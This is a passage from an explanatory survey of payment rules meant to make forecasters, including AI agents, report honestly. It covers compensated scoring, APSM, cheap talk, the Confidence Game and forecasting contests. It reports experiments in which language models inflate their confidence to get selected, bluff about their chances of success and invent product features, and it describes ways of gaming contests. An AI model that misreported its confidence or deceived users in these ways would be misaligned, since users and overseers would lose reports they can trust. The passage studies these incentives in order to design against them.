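Boutilier's solution is for the principal to pay a proper score and deduct whatever the decision was worth to the forecaster, which leaves only the score. In the example above, the principal would charge an agent 0.04 on approval and could return the approval threshold to 60%. An agent that believes 59% and reports 60% would gain 0.04 from the approval, pay the 0.04 charge and lose 0.0001 in expected score. Boutilier proves that every payment rule that makes honesty optimal has this form.

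The principal does not have to explain its decision policy in advance. It can announce the score and promise to deduct whatever its decision turns out to be worth to the forecaster. The deduction may also depend on the outcome. For instance, the division head would pay more if the officer funded her product and it succeeded than if it failed.

The forecaster may prefer to stay silent if it expects the principal to make the forecaster's preferred decision anyway, because it can then keep the full benefit by not forecasting. To guarantee that the forecaster takes part, the principal may have to add a payment as large as the biggest difference between what the possible decisions are worth to the forecaster. Boutilier therefore recommends forecasters who have little stake in the decision, whose interests are close to the principal's, or who have no choice about taking part.

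Compensation produces honest forecasts, but Lovén and Tarkoma show that it does not improve approval decisions if a high enough bar is available. It is mainly useful when someone else relies on the forecast. It also requires a way to reduce the agent's reward by the value of approval. A developer can do this during training, but a principal that uses a finished model may have no reward to reduce.

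### How the audited pivot mechanism works

Zhou and colleagues apply Boutilier's repair, which they call compensated proper scoring (CPS), to groups of agents that compete for a few places. They also propose an extension, the Audited Pivot Scoring Mechanism (APSM). To the benefit that an agent gets if the coordinator selects it, APSM adds four amounts:

- **Compensation.** The coordinator subtracts the benefit of being selected.
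- **Value of the contribution.** A selected agent earns the value of its place if its contribution turns out to be relevant, and nothing if it does not. In the experiments, the first place is worth 1 and the second 0.63.
- **Pivot charge.** The agent pays for what the others lose because it takes part. To calculate this, the coordinator works out the best selection without the agent and compares the others' expected contributions, according to their reports, with what they contribute when the agent is present. The idea comes from auction theory.
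- **Brier score.** The agent receives 1 minus the squared error of its report, whether or not the coordinator selects it.

The coordinator checks outcomes for only a random sample of agents and scales up the payments that depend on those checks so that their average stays the same.

Suppose there is one place, worth 1, and being selected brings an extra benefit of 1. An agent believes its contribution has a 50% chance of being relevant. Its only rival reports 60%. The table compares the agent's expected payoff from honestly reporting 50% with its expected payoff from claiming 61% to win the place.

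| Payment rule | Reports 50%, not selected | Reports 61%, selected | Gain from lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection benefit and Brier score | 0.750 | 1.738 | +0.988 |
| CPS | 0.750 | 0.738 | −0.012 |
| APSM | 0.750 | 0.638 | −0.112 |

CPS makes lying only slightly unprofitable. Under APSM, the agent also earns 0.5 on average for its contribution and pays 0.6 for displacing its rival, so the lie costs it another 0.1. This additional cost matters a good deal near a cut-off, because it is proportional to the gap between the agent and its rival, while the Brier penalty is proportional to the square of the misreport.

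The mechanism still needs the Brier score, because without it the agent is paid the same for any report that leads to the same selection. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, an agent that believes the probability is 16.5% could report anything from 1% to 36% without affecting its payoff.

### Experiments with language models

To see whether models inflate their confidence without help, Zhou and colleagues ran 200 web-search queries in which six agents competed for two places. The agents were two copies each of Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The researchers first recorded each agent's confidence, then asked for it again under different payoffs, as described in section 1.

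When the prompt offered only the benefit of selection, reports were on average 21.8 percentage points higher than a second report with no payoff attached. Among the agents whose first report was below the cut-off, 95.8% crossed it. When the researchers added a Brier score, the average difference fell to 7.0 percentage points, but 51.6% of these agents still crossed the cut-off.

A payoff-maximizing agent would have lied more than these models did. Selection was worth 1 in these experiments, and a misreport can never worsen the expected Brier score by more than 1, so crossing the cut-off should have raised the agent's total payoff in almost every case. The smaller average rise could be explained by the score giving agents a reason to stop just above the cut-off, but it gives hardly any agent a reason to stay below. The models that stayed below may have taken the mention of an accuracy score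 as a hint to be careful, much as the models in section 3 responded to wording.

In a second experiment, the models could use a calculator that listed the expected payoff of every permitted report. The calculator did not mark the best one, and each model still chose its own report.

| Payment rule | Average distance from first confidence | Agents crossing the cut-off | Queries with the same selection as honest reports | Reports with the highest payoff |
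|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection benefit and Brier score | 0.325 | 75.3% | 0.0% | 78.3% |
| CPS | 0.007 | 2.1% | 92.5% | 93.7% |
| APSM | 0.014 | 0.8% | 85.5% | 86.7% |

Without compensation, a larger share of agents crossed the cut-off than in the first experiment. The calculator probably helped them see that lying was to their advantage, but the prompt also listed the rivals' reports, which made the cut-off easy to find. With compensation, agents almost stopped inflating their reports. CPS reproduced the honest selection significantly more often than APSM, but APSM's reports had a slightly lower squared error.

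This is good evidence that models will report honestly when a table shows them that honesty pays best. It is weaker evidence for using CPS or APSM without such a table, because Zhou and colleagues didn't test either one without it. The prompt also contained the model's first confidence, so a model could appear honest by copying that number.

The agents' honest reports were also poor forecasts. Their squared error was 0.412 under CPS and 0.403 under APSM, worse than the 0.25 an agent would have scored by always answering 50%. The payment rules recovered the agents' initial forecasts, which were often wrong.

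### Replays with a perfect optimizer

Zhou and colleagues also replaced the models' final choice with a program that picked the best-paying report for each frozen belief. These replays test the payment rules rather than the behavior of language models. On the web-search queries, reports under an uncompensated Brier score differed from the beliefs by 0.354 on average, and the selection never matched the one honest reports would give. Under APSM, the difference was 0.001 and the selection matched 99.2% of the time. On a standard ranking measure, the quality of the retrieved documents was 0.328 with the Brier score, 0.452 with APSM, and 0.453 with honest reports.

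A second replay used 50 database failures, with six specialist agents competing to have their diagnoses passed on. The success rate of the two selected diagnoses rose from 62.7% with an uncompensated Brier score to 90.7% under APSM. The improvement shows how much strategic reports can harm a decision. The honesty itself was expected, since the program maximized a payoff that the researchers had designed to make honesty optimal. CPS also recovered every belief in this replay.

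More accurate beliefs did not prevent misreports. When the agents revised their confidence together before reporting, the squared error of their beliefs fell from 0.414 to 0.198. But with the uncompensated Brier score, the program then moved the reports away from these beliefs by 0.221 on average. DeepSeek had the most accurate beliefs of the three models, but the program moved its reports the furthest from them, by 0.668. The same program chose all the reports, so this does not make DeepSeek more strategic than the others. The size of a misreport depends partly on how far the belief is from the cut-off.

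APSM's advantage appears when the optimizer makes mistakes. Zhou and colleagues added random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05 to the calculated payoffs. These errors changed the selection in 18.6% of cases under CPS and 11.2% under APSM. CPS matched APSM only when its Brier score had about eight times the weight, which also makes the payments much more variable.

### When the designer misjudges the second payment

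Every repair so far requires the designer to know what the decision is worth to the forecaster. To test this, Zhou and colleagues let the true benefit of selection differ from the amount the coordinator deducted. Both mechanisms reproduced the honest selection every time when the two amounts matched, but with an error of 5%, APSM did so in 46.5% of cases and CPS in about 15%.

Such a small error does so much damage because of the cut-off. When selection is worth 1 and the coordinator deducts 0.95, a benefit of 0.05 remains. Under CPS, that is enough to outweigh the expected loss from a misreport of up to 22 points. In the earlier example with one place, the agent that believed 50% would now gain by claiming 61% under CPS but would still lose under APSM. APSM also fails if the race is close enough. Zhou and colleagues prove that however small the remaining benefit, there are cases near the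 cut-off in which an agent gains by inflating its forecast.

Boutilier's analysis is more reassuring about the consequences. If the principal knows each value to within a range of width *δ*, the forecaster can gain at most 2*δ* by misreporting. A score that penalizes misreports heavily enough then limits their size. A small misreport also does limited damage, because it can change the decision only when the belief is close to the threshold, where the principal is nearly indifferent between the two choices. Boutilier therefore suggests a scoring rule that penalizes misreports most heavily near the thresholds that matter most. A rule with limited payments can do this only by penalizing misreports less elsewhere (see section 2).

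The problem is harder when each forecaster's stake is private. *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (Wüthrich, York and Parkes, 2023) gives the example of a city that asks experts to estimate the risk of a hurricane. The higher their average estimate, the more the city invests in flood barriers. One expert has ties to a construction company and gains from every dollar invested. Another owns property that would lose value if the barriers were built. The city doesn't know who has which interest, so it cannot deduct the right amounts.

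Wüthrich and colleagues prove that no finite budget for scoring payments can guarantee the right investment, unless the city ignores the experts. In this example, leaving aside constants and logarithmic factors, the worst-case error is at least

(total stakes / budget) × (slope² / number of experts),

where the slope is how strongly the investment responds to the average estimate. A city that responds twice as strongly therefore risks four times the error. Doubling the number of experts halves the error but leaves each with half the payment, and so with less reason to do careful work. The paper also gives a payment rule that comes close to this limit by concentrating the payments where the decision is most sensitive to the reports.

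Bribes are easier to prevent than private interests. In the model, the company bribes an expert by offering a share of every dollar the city invests, including dollars the city would have invested anyway. If the scoring payments are large enough, a bribe changes the investment so little that it costs the company more than the company gains. A rational company then offers nothing, and the city makes the decision it intended.

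A developer that trains a model for both accuracy and approval can set their relative weights. Lovén and Tarkoma suggest raising the weight on accuracy when the stakes are high, which reduces inflation. A principal that uses someone else's model would have to estimate how much approval is worth to the model. The principal could tell the model its true chance of success, as Arghal and colleagues did, and find the lowest true chance at which the model still claims enough to pass the bar. If the model starts claiming 80% when its true chance reaches 55%, approval is worth about 0.06 to it in units of Brier score, assuming it maximizes its payoff. The estimate may not hold for real tasks, where the model has to rely on its own belief about its chance of success.

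## Payment for being hired or believed

Many AI agents are not scored on their forecasts. The coding agent from section 1 earns its fee whenever a user delegates a job to it, and a sales assistant gains when a customer buys. The only restraint on such an agent is that listeners may discount what it says or stop hiring it.

### Cheap talk

Economists call a message cheap talk if it is free to send, non-binding and unverifiable. In 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much such messages can convey when the speaker and the listener want different things. *Truthful AI Advisors*, the benchmark from section 1, uses their standard example, in which only the adviser knows a certain value between 0 and 1. The listener wants to pick that value, but the adviser wants her to pick a slightly higher one. The difference between the two values is the adviser's bias.

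Suppose the bias is 0.04. If the listener believed every number, the adviser would add 0.04. If she expected this and subtracted 0.04, the adviser would add 0.08, and so on. She therefore has no reason to trust an exact number from the adviser.

The adviser's report can still be credible if it is vague. With a bias of 0.04, the adviser can truthfully name one of four ranges: 0 to 0.01, 0.01 to 0.18, 0.18 to 0.51, or 0.51 to 1. The listener then picks the middle of that range. If the true value is 0.15, the adviser would like her to pick 0.19. Naming the correct range makes her pick 0.095. Naming the next one up makes her pick 0.345, which is further from 0.19, so the adviser does best by telling the truth.

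Each range has to be longer than the one below it by four times the bias, so a larger bias allows fewer ranges. At a bias of 0.25 or more, the adviser can convey nothing. Its lack of credibility hurts the adviser too. With a bias of 0.04, the average squared distance between the listener's choice and the adviser's ideal is 0.0148, compared with 0.0016 if the adviser could commit to revealing the exact value.

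### Language models as advisers

*Truthful AI Advisors* first ran this game on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B, collecting 3,000 messages from each. It used the neutral, payoff-maximizing and honesty prompts from section 1. The table compares the models' messages with the most informative ones the theory allows. Informativeness runs from 0, when the listener learns nothing from the message, to 1, when the listener learns the value.

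| Bias | Ranges in theory | Informativeness in theory | Informativeness of the models | Amount the models added to a true value near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.94 | 0.007 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.035 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.077 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.130 |

The models became less informative as the bias grew, as Crawford and Sobel's theory predicts, but they revealed far more than it allows. They nearly always gave a number, roughly the true value plus their bias, rather than a range. People in laboratory versions of the game also tend to reveal more than the theory predicts.

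The messages were inflated, although the researchers interpret this result as excess truthfulness. They were informative only because a listener who knows the bias can subtract it. A listener who trusted the number would have picked exactly what the adviser wanted, so adding the bias is the adviser's best strategy against a trusting listener. Against a listener who corrects for the bias, adding it does no worse than telling the truth. The listener in the study was a statistical program that had learned how each model's numbers related to the true values, so being vague would only have lowered the adviser's payoff.

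The wording of the prompt made little difference to how informative the messages were. Under the payoff-maximizing prompt, they were 0.04 more informative than under the honesty prompt by one way of reading them, and 0.02 less informative by another. This measure cannot show whether the honesty prompt reduced inflation, because adding a constant to every message leaves the messages just as informative. But the amounts in the last column, which are averages over all three prompts, are close to the full bias, so the honesty prompt can't have stopped the models from inflating. Llama, one of the four models, may not have been acting strategically at all. When the researchers asked what the adviser and the listener each wanted, it answered correctly only once out of 15 times, while Claude was correct every time.

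The researchers later added four reasoning models and told all eight models how many ranges the theory allows. Depending on the bias, GPT-5.5 named a correct range in 65% to 80% of its messages, and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 84% to 99%. The four older models never named one. The newer models can evidently work out the rest of the theory's answer from that hint, though following that answer lowered their payoff at the smallest bias.

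### The Confidence Game

In Arghal and colleagues' Confidence Game, the listener is a user with a task to complete, and she does not know whether the speaker, an AI agent, is biased. Completing the task is worth 1 to her. She can do it herself, which always works but takes 0.50 worth of effort, or pay the agent a fee of 0.10 and risk failure. Hiring the agent is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 60%. The agent has an 85% chance of succeeding on an easy task and a 15% chance on a hard one. It knows which kind it faces and reports either high or low confidence.

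The user doesn't know whether the agent is honest or how able it is. An honest agent always reports its true chance of success, while a strategic one reports whatever earns it the most fees. An able agent finds 80% of tasks easy, while a less able one finds only 20% easy. A single report can make the user more confident of one quality and less confident of the other. For example, low confidence suggests that the agent is honest, because a strategic agent would usually claim more, but also that it is less able.

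The user sees whether the agent succeeds only if she hires it instead of doing the task herself. The game has two rounds, and the second represents all the later work the agent could lose.

### Why honest reporting breaks down

Suppose every agent reports honestly and the user knows it. She will then read high confidence as an 85% chance of success. If the agent fails, she will blame bad luck, since honest agents fail on 15% of easy tasks. An agent with a hard task can therefore claim high confidence, collect the fee and probably fail, without damaging its reputation. In the last round, it has no future work to protect anyway. Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium in either round, meaning that once everyone expects honesty, a strategic agent gains by misreporting.

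A failure can damage the agent's reputation only if the user already suspects that some agents bluff. How much the agent bluffs then depends on how much a failure would reduce the user's trust and how much the agent values the first fee relative to the second. The table covers agents that the user trusts enough to hire only when they report high confidence.

| Effect of the first job on the user's trust | Agent bluffs on every hard task | Agent bluffs on some hard tasks |
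|---|---|---|
| Trust survives even a failure | Always | Never |
| Trust survives a success but not a failure | If the first fee has more than 46% of the total weight | If it has less |
| Trust does not survive, whatever the outcome | If the first fee has more than 50% of the total weight | If it has less |

An agent that bluffs on a hard task gains the first fee but has an 85% chance of failing and losing the second. Bluffing every time is therefore profitable if the first fee is worth more than 85% of the second, which means the first fee has more than 46% of the total weight.

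When the first fee has less weight than this, the agent would lose too much future work if it bluffed every time. But if it never bluffed, a failure would lose it no future work, so it would have a reason to start. In the simplest case, it bluffs just often enough that one failure leaves the user undecided about hiring it again. She forgives about 61% of failures when the first fee has 25% of the weight and about 94% when it has 5%, but the agent bluffs at the same rate in both cases. So, at least in this range, caring more about later work doesn't make the agent more honest. In other cases it bluffs more often, because a low report has to be strong enough evidence of honesty to make up for what it suggests about the agent's ability.

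A better reputation doesn't make the agent more honest either. If the user is confident that the agent is honest and able, she will blame a failure on bad luck, so the agent can bluff on every hard task.

Agents can gain by under-reporting their confidence, but only under unusual conditions. An agent that expects to fail may prefer not to be hired, since the user then sees no failure. However, reporting low confidence on an easy task helps the agent only if the user treats low confidence as at least as good a sign as high confidence. Users are unlikely to do this, because honest agents always report high confidence on easy tasks. Arghal and colleagues prove that under-reporting requires the user to think the agent is more likely to be strategic than honest. In these equilibria, the strategic agent reports low confidence on every easy task and high confidence on some of the hard ones.

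### A language model in the agent's place

Arghal and colleagues then put OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B in the agent's role. They told it whether its chance of success was 85% or 15%, what the user believed about it, and how much weight each round had. They combined 25 combinations of beliefs with 4 weights to create 100 situations, and in each situation they asked for 20 reports on each kind of task. A formula simulated the user by updating beliefs and choosing the better option.

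The model claimed high confidence on 98% of the easy tasks and on 56% of the hard ones, which it knew it would probably fail. It bluffed in this way on hard tasks at least half the time in 75 of the 100 situations. However, the prompt described the model as strategic, told it to maximize its payoff and pointed out that a strategic agent's signal need not match its true chance. The result therefore shows how the model plays a self-interested agent, but is weak evidence of how often it would bluff without such instructions. With four other versions of the prompt and the same situations, the model bluffed on 62% to 86% of hard tasks.

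Where the theory predicts a bluff on every hard task, the model bluffed on 72%. It seems to have bluffed less than predicted because it underestimated how favorably the user would respond. It estimated that she would hire it after a high report 68% of the time, when she would always have done so. Even when its reputation was safe, it estimated that it would earn less than half of the second fee. When its estimates favored one report, it chose that report 95% of the time, but it gave the estimates and the report in the same answer, so it may have adjusted the estimates to fit.

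In a second experiment, the model had to judge its own chances. The researchers asked it 478 multiple-choice mathematics questions, some more than once, both outside the game and as part of it.

| | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 82.2% | 85.8% |
| Correct answers | 72.6% | 66.5% |
| Gap between confidence and accuracy | 0.096 | 0.192 |
| Average confidence when right minus when wrong | 0.285 | 0.139 |
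| Correct answers among reports of 90% or more | 86.8% | 74.0% |

The gap between confidence and accuracy doubled, but inflated confidence explains only about a third of the increase. The rest comes from worse answers, and the researchers could not find out why the game made them worse. The model's reports also became less informative, which is better evidence of misreporting. In the game, 56% of reports were exactly 100%, and the model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much less well. When its plain confidence was below 60%, it claimed at least 60% in the game about two-thirds of the time.

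### What the user loses

Arghal and colleagues used the reports from the first experiment to calculate how much dishonest reports hurt the user. They measured the loss against what she would gain by using an honest agent instead of doing every task herself. A user who takes reports at face value loses 68% of that gain. Even a user who knows exactly how often each kind of agent bluffs would still suffer 71% of this loss.

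Being wary does not help the user, because the reports no longer contain the information she needs. Suppose a strategic agent gets easy and hard tasks equally often and bluffs at the measured rate. After a high report, it has about a 59.6% chance of success, just below the 60% at which hiring it is worthwhile. A wary user will therefore do every task herself, including the easy half that an honest agent would have identified. A trusting user will hire the agent after every high report and lose slightly more on the hard tasks it bluffs on than she saves on the easy ones.

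Better agents reduce the damage but do not remove it. If all agents are strategic, a trusting user is worse off than with no agent unless at least 64% of them are able. Even if all are able, she loses 36% of the possible gain. The researchers calculated these figures without testing real users. They measured the model's reports only in the first round and assumed that it would always report high confidence in the second, where about two-thirds of the trusting user's loss occurs. They also used the prompt that produced the least bluffing. With the worst of the other prompts, the loss was 85%.

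### Can reputation replace a score?

A user who remembers an AI's failures in effect scores it and rewards it with future work. But she sees outcomes only for the jobs she delegates, and her response to a failure depends on what she already believes. Earlier theory gives mixed results on whether the prospect of future work helps. Arghal and colleagues cite a 1985 model by Sobel in which an adviser is more honest at first to build credibility. They also cite a 2003 model by Ely and Välimäki in which a mechanic's wish to look good can lead customers to stop hiring him.

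Reputation did not reliably help customers in the simulated 16-round markets for expert advice from section 3. Erlei and Meub compared markets where customers could recognize individual experts with markets where they could not. When the experts were self-interested, customers earned $55 in total if they could recognize them and $160 if they could not. The effect reversed when the prompt gave the experts no objective, with customers earning $184 if they could recognize the experts and $103 if they could not. Recognizable experts with no objective cheated slightly less, but most still planned to cheat. In similar experiments with people, reputation has helped more consistently.

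One explanation is that the customers chose experts by price and kept going back to those who had cheated them. The fixed number of rounds may also matter. An expert has no reputation to protect in round 16, the last round, so customers should expect it to cheat then regardless of its past behavior. Behaving well in round 15 therefore gains it nothing, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Standard theory for self-interested players predicts that reputation will have no effect in such a game.

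A platform can strengthen the incentive that reputation provides by setting the penalties itself. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, simulated a marketplace in which language models write product listings. Even when instructed to be honest, the models invented features in 63% to 80% of cases under competitive pressure. The platform cannot check the products, so it relies only on buyers' complaints to lower a seller's star rating, which reduces the seller's sales. Some of these complaints come from satisfied buyers who complain by mistake.

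A penalty proportional to complaints has two weaknesses. It punishes honest sellers for mistaken complaints, and in the simulations they lost 9% of their sales under a strong version of it. It may also be too mild for trusted sellers, because buyers examine their claims less closely and so complain less often about each lie. Yang and colleagues assume this second effect and do not measure it. They propose the penalty

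*c*(1 + *λr*) × max(0, *D* − *τ*),

where *D* is the complaint rate, *r* is the seller's reputation from 0 to 1, and *c* sets the overall strength. The threshold *τ*, about 7.5% in the simulations, excuses the normal level of mistaken complaints. With *λ* at about 3.6, a seller with a perfect rating loses 4.6 times as much for the same excess of complaints as one with the lowest rating. Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule.

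The same trade-off exists for forecasts. Honest agents sometimes fail, so a user who punishes every failure will punish honest agents too. If she excuses a normal number of failures, an agent can hide some bluffs among them. In the Confidence Game, an agent can bluff most freely once it is trusted, and the harsher treatment of trusted sellers addresses this problem.

However, the penalty alone barely changed what the models wrote. They became more honest only when Yang and colleagues added a short note after each fall in a seller's rating, telling the seller to watch its reputation and sales and to reconsider anything that might have reduced them. When the note stayed in the model's memory, the share of added features that were invented fell by about 60 percentage points in the two models that invented most, and by 17 and 34 points in the other two. A generic note at the same moments had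 no such effect. When Yang and colleagues instead told the models in every round that inventing features harms reputation and sales, the invented share stayed near 50%, compared with 6% to 31% with the note.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the models were protecting their sales. But they found that a version of the note shown every round made sellers honest even when they lost nothing by lying. This suggests that much of the effect came from the note's wording, as in the experiments of section 3. A platform's reputation penalties may therefore take customers away from dishonest sellers without making those sellers more honest.

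In the Confidence Game, a small penalty for inaccurate reports would work better than reputation. Suppose the user subtracts 0.2 times the squared error of the agent's report from the fee whenever she hires it. On a hard task, a report of 85% costs the agent 0.12 on average, more than the fee of 0.10, so it does better to report 15% and go without the job. On an easy task, the average cost is only about 0.03, so the agent still gains from being hired. Honest reporting is then its best choice in both rounds, even if it doesn't care about its reputation. However, the agent would have to pay the user about 0.04 after each failure, and the user in Arghal and colleagues' game can't demand this. She owes the full fee whether or not the agent succeeds.

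## Prizes for the best forecaster and profits from trading

A proper scoring rule gives a forecaster a reason to be honest only if the forecaster's reward is its own score. Many contests instead reward only the forecasters with the best scores. The rewards in this section are prizes, leaderboard places and trading profits, and they usually go to a model's developer.

### Why a prize for the best score rewards exaggeration

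Suppose ten forecasters all believe that an event has a 70% chance of happening. The one with the best Brier score wins a prize, and a random draw settles ties. If all ten report 70%, each has a 10% chance of winning. If one reports 100% instead, it wins whenever the event happens, so its chance of winning rises to 70%. Its expected Brier score worsens from 0.21 to 0.30, but the prize gives it no incentive to minimize that score.

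The other nine have the same incentive. But if everyone reports 100%, a forecaster can do better by reporting 0%, because it then wins alone whenever the event does not happen. When seven forecasters report 100% and three report 0%, each has a 10% chance of winning and cannot improve it by changing its report. The average of the ten reports is still 70%, but no one can tell from a single report what its forecaster believes. A forecaster that honestly reported 70% would never win, because the 100% reports would beat it if the event happened and the 0% reports would beat it if not. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) also points out that a perfect forecaster can have no chance of winning.

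In a longer version of the paper, Witkowski and colleagues (2021) prove that a contest cannot make honesty the only best strategy if it picks the winner without using chance. A forecaster can report infinitely many probabilities, but such a contest has only a finite number of possible results, so some different reports must give exactly the same chance of winning.

### More questions and different information

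Adding questions does not solve the problem if all the forecasters have the same information. In a contest with 100 questions, the tenth forecaster can copy the others on 99 and report 100% on the last. Everyone gets the same score on the 99 copied questions, so the tenth forecaster still has a 70% chance of winning.

When forecasters have different information, their total scores grow further apart, and exaggerating one forecast is less likely to change who wins. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated a perfect forecaster competing against 30 others for a place in the top three, in a contest with five questions that asked for numerical estimates. With honest forecasts, the perfect forecaster reached the top three 13.5% of the time, not much more than the 10% expected by chance. Distorting its forecast on one question raised this to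 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%. In contests with more than about ten questions, distorting a single forecast helped much less.

A forecaster that is much better than its rivals has the opposite incentive. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (2024) shows that it should move its reports toward theirs, even when there are many questions, because this reduces the effect of luck. Suppose a forecaster leads its only rival by 0.20 Brier points with one question left. It believes the event has a 70% chance of happening, and the rival reports 20%. If it reports 70% and the event does not happen, it loses 0.45 points to the rival, which is more than its lead, so it loses the contest. If it reports 40%, it wins whether or not the event happens.

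### Evidence from human contests

Kaggle, a platform for data science contests, holds an annual contest to forecast the US college basketball tournament. Andrew Landgraf, who created the winning model in 2017, told Kaggle that he had modeled his competitors' likely submissions as well as the games. He then searched for the submission most likely to finish in the top five, which carried prizes. According to *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021), the contest had 442 forecasters and the equivalent of 2,278 yes-or-no events. But that is the number of possible pairings among 68 teams, and the tournament has only 67 games, so luck mattered more than the figure suggests. Landgraf's account doesn't show how common his strategy is or whether he would have won without it.

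A platform can also make a proper rule improper by the way it averages scores over time. Sempere and Lawsen proved this for the rule used on Good Judgment Open and CSET-Foretell, two public forecasting sites where people update their forecasts as news arrives. The rule averaged a forecaster's Brier scores over the days a question was open. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening in exactly two weeks and cannot happen later. If it happens, the question closes at once, and the early forecast determines the whole score. If it doesn't happen, the question stays open for a year. The early forecast then makes up only 2/52 of the score, and the forecaster can safely report 0% for the other 50 weeks. The expected score for an early report *p* is

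0.1(1 − *p*)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × *p*².

Lower values are better, and the lowest is at *p* = 74%, so a forecaster that believes the probability is 10% does best to report 74%. For a 1% chance on the first day of a two-year question, Sempere and Lawsen put the best report at 99.86%. That appears to be a mistake, since their formula gives about 88%, but 88% is still far above 1%.

The remedy is to set each day's weight in advance, so that the first two weeks count for 2/52 of the score whether or not the event happens. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes such a correction. Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew about the flaw and had raised it during an earlier US government tournament, where other participants voted against fixing it. Good Judgment's private platform for superforecasters uses a proper scoring rule. A developer who trains a model on daily forecasts could easily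 make the same mistake.

### A lottery that rewards honesty

Witkowski and colleagues' solution is to choose the winner by lottery. Each of the *n* forecasters gets a score between 0 and 1, such as 1 minus its Brier score, and its chance of winning is

1/*n* + (1/*n*) × (its score − the average score of the others).

These chances are never negative and always add up to 1. A forecaster cannot affect the others' scores, so it maximizes its chance of winning by maximizing its own expected score, which it does by reporting its belief. In the example with ten forecasters, the tenth has a 10% chance of winning if it reports 70% like the others, and a 9.1% chance if it reports 100%. As with the binarized scoring rule in section 2, its attitude to risk makes no difference. With several questions, the organizer averages each forecaster's chances across them.

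The disadvantage is that the best forecaster usually loses. Even if it is always certain and right while the others are always certain and wrong, its chance of winning is only 2/*n* with *n* forecasters, or 20% with ten. If its average score is 0.05 better than everyone else's, its chance with ten forecasters is 10.5%.

Witkowski and colleagues therefore propose a second version, which holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. Honesty is still the best strategy, provided that the forecaster can't use information about one question to predict the others. With enough questions, the best forecaster is almost certain to win the prize, but the number needed is very large. With 300 questions and the same lead of 0.05, the best forecaster would win 31.5 lotteries on average and each rival would win 29.8, while each total typically varies by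 about 5 through luck. The best forecaster would need roughly 26,000 questions to have a 98% chance of finishing ahead of any particular rival.

Publishing a ranking by score can bring back the incentive to exaggerate, even if the organizer awards the money by lottery, because reputation can matter more to forecasters than prize money, as Sempere and Lawsen point out. They suggest keeping the winners anonymous, but a company that enters a contest to advertise its model would find that hard to accept.

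### Bot tournaments

Each year, Metaculus holds three main tournaments for AI forecasting bots, with about $50,000 in prizes and 300 to 500 questions per tournament. It also runs MiniBench, a series of two-week contests with about $1,000 in prizes and 60 questions each. On each question, a bot's peer score is 100 times the difference between its log score and the average log score of the other bots. The total of a bot's peer scores determines its rank, and its share of the prize money is proportional to the square of that total. A bot with a negative total gets nothing. In an example from Metaculus' *Introducing Simpler, Fairer Tournament Scores*, forecasters with totals of 1,200, 600 and 300 receive $762, $190 and $48 of a $1,000 prize pool.

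Metaculus describes this rule as "essentially proper" when a tournament has enough independent questions. Squaring rewards risk, because the average of a squared total equals the square of the average total plus the total's variance. But the effect is small for a strong bot in a long tournament. GreeneiBot2, which won in spring 2026, scored 5,442 points. Suppose a bot with that expected total puts the probability at 70% on one question, while all its rivals report 50%. By a rough calculation, its best report is about 70.3%. In a MiniBench contest, an equally good bot's expected total would be only about 1,130 points, and its best report would be just under 72%. Weaker bots have more incentive to take risks, especially since a very negative total is no worse for them than a slightly negative one.

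Prizes proportional to a forecaster's total score, rather than its square, would reward risk less. Sylvain explains in *New Tournament Scoring* that Metaculus rejected them because they spread the money too thinly. If past tournaments had used squared scores, the best forecaster would have received 21% of the money on average, and the top ten 73%.

Developers who care mostly about coming first still have an incentive to exaggerate under the prize formula. In spring 2026, the runner-up finished 149 points behind GreeneiBot2, whose total had a standard error of about 540 points, so luck could easily have reversed the order. The log score makes large exaggerations a poor way to close such a gap, because a bot that reports 99% instead of 70% gains 35 points if the event happens but loses 340 if it doesn't.

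There is no clear evidence yet that bots exaggerate to win these tournaments. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of Metaculus' analyses, suggests that caution is more common among the best bots. In a survey after the fall 2025 tournament, 38% of winning developers said they kept their bots' forecasts within fixed limits. The share was 47% among the top 15 and 29% in the bottom half of the winners. The likely reason, according to the synthesis, is that a bot can lose a season's gains by misreading one question and answering with near certainty. However, the survey doesn't show what the models believed, and a bot could still exaggerate within its limits.

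The models may not be told that they are competing. Metaculus publishes the prompt for its own bots, which describes the model as a professional forecaster interviewing for a job and doesn't mention rivals or prizes. A developer who wanted such a bot to maximize its chance of finishing first would have to add that strategy by changing the prompt, training the model further or writing code that adjusts the forecasts.

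### Entering many versions of a model

A developer with several bots can gamble without much risk. On a single question, one bot can report 100% and another 0%, so one of them beats every honest rival. With ten yes-or-no questions, 1,024 bots could cover every combination of answers, and one of them would get a perfect score.

A developer can also gain by entering many honest versions, because it benefits from the luckiest one. If 20 equally good versions had independent scores with GreeneiBot2's standard error, the best would finish about 1,000 points above their average. Versions of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real advantage would be smaller. Sempere and Lawsen also describe how a forecaster can use puppet accounts to make bad forecasts, which lower the other contestants' average score and so raise the forecaster's relative score.

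The *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* allows each user only one bot that can win prizes, and the general contest rules (Metaculus, 2025) disqualify anyone who enters more than once. But no contest rule stops a developer from testing many versions in private and entering the one that ranks highest. Exaggerated forecasts make scores vary more, so versions that exaggerate can be overrepresented at the top even if they are less accurate on average.

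### How a market can pay for honest forecasts

In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a forecast. The economist Robin Hanson designed an automated market that pays each trader for improving this forecast. As *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008) explains, a trader who moves the price earns

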